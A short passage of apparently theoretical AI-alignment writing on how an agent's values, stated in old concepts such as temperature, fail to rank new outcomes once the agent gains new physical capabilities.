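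Shared data is less of a problem when comparing one agent's old and new values, because the agent keeps its earlier observations and the theorem already assumes agreement about some observables. Differences of scale matter more, because new physics may let the agent do things its old concepts don't cover. If it learns to arrange molecules one at a time, it can build things that are far from equilibrium and have no single temperature. A utility stated in terms of temperature doesn't rank these things, so a distance measured through temperature leaves them out.
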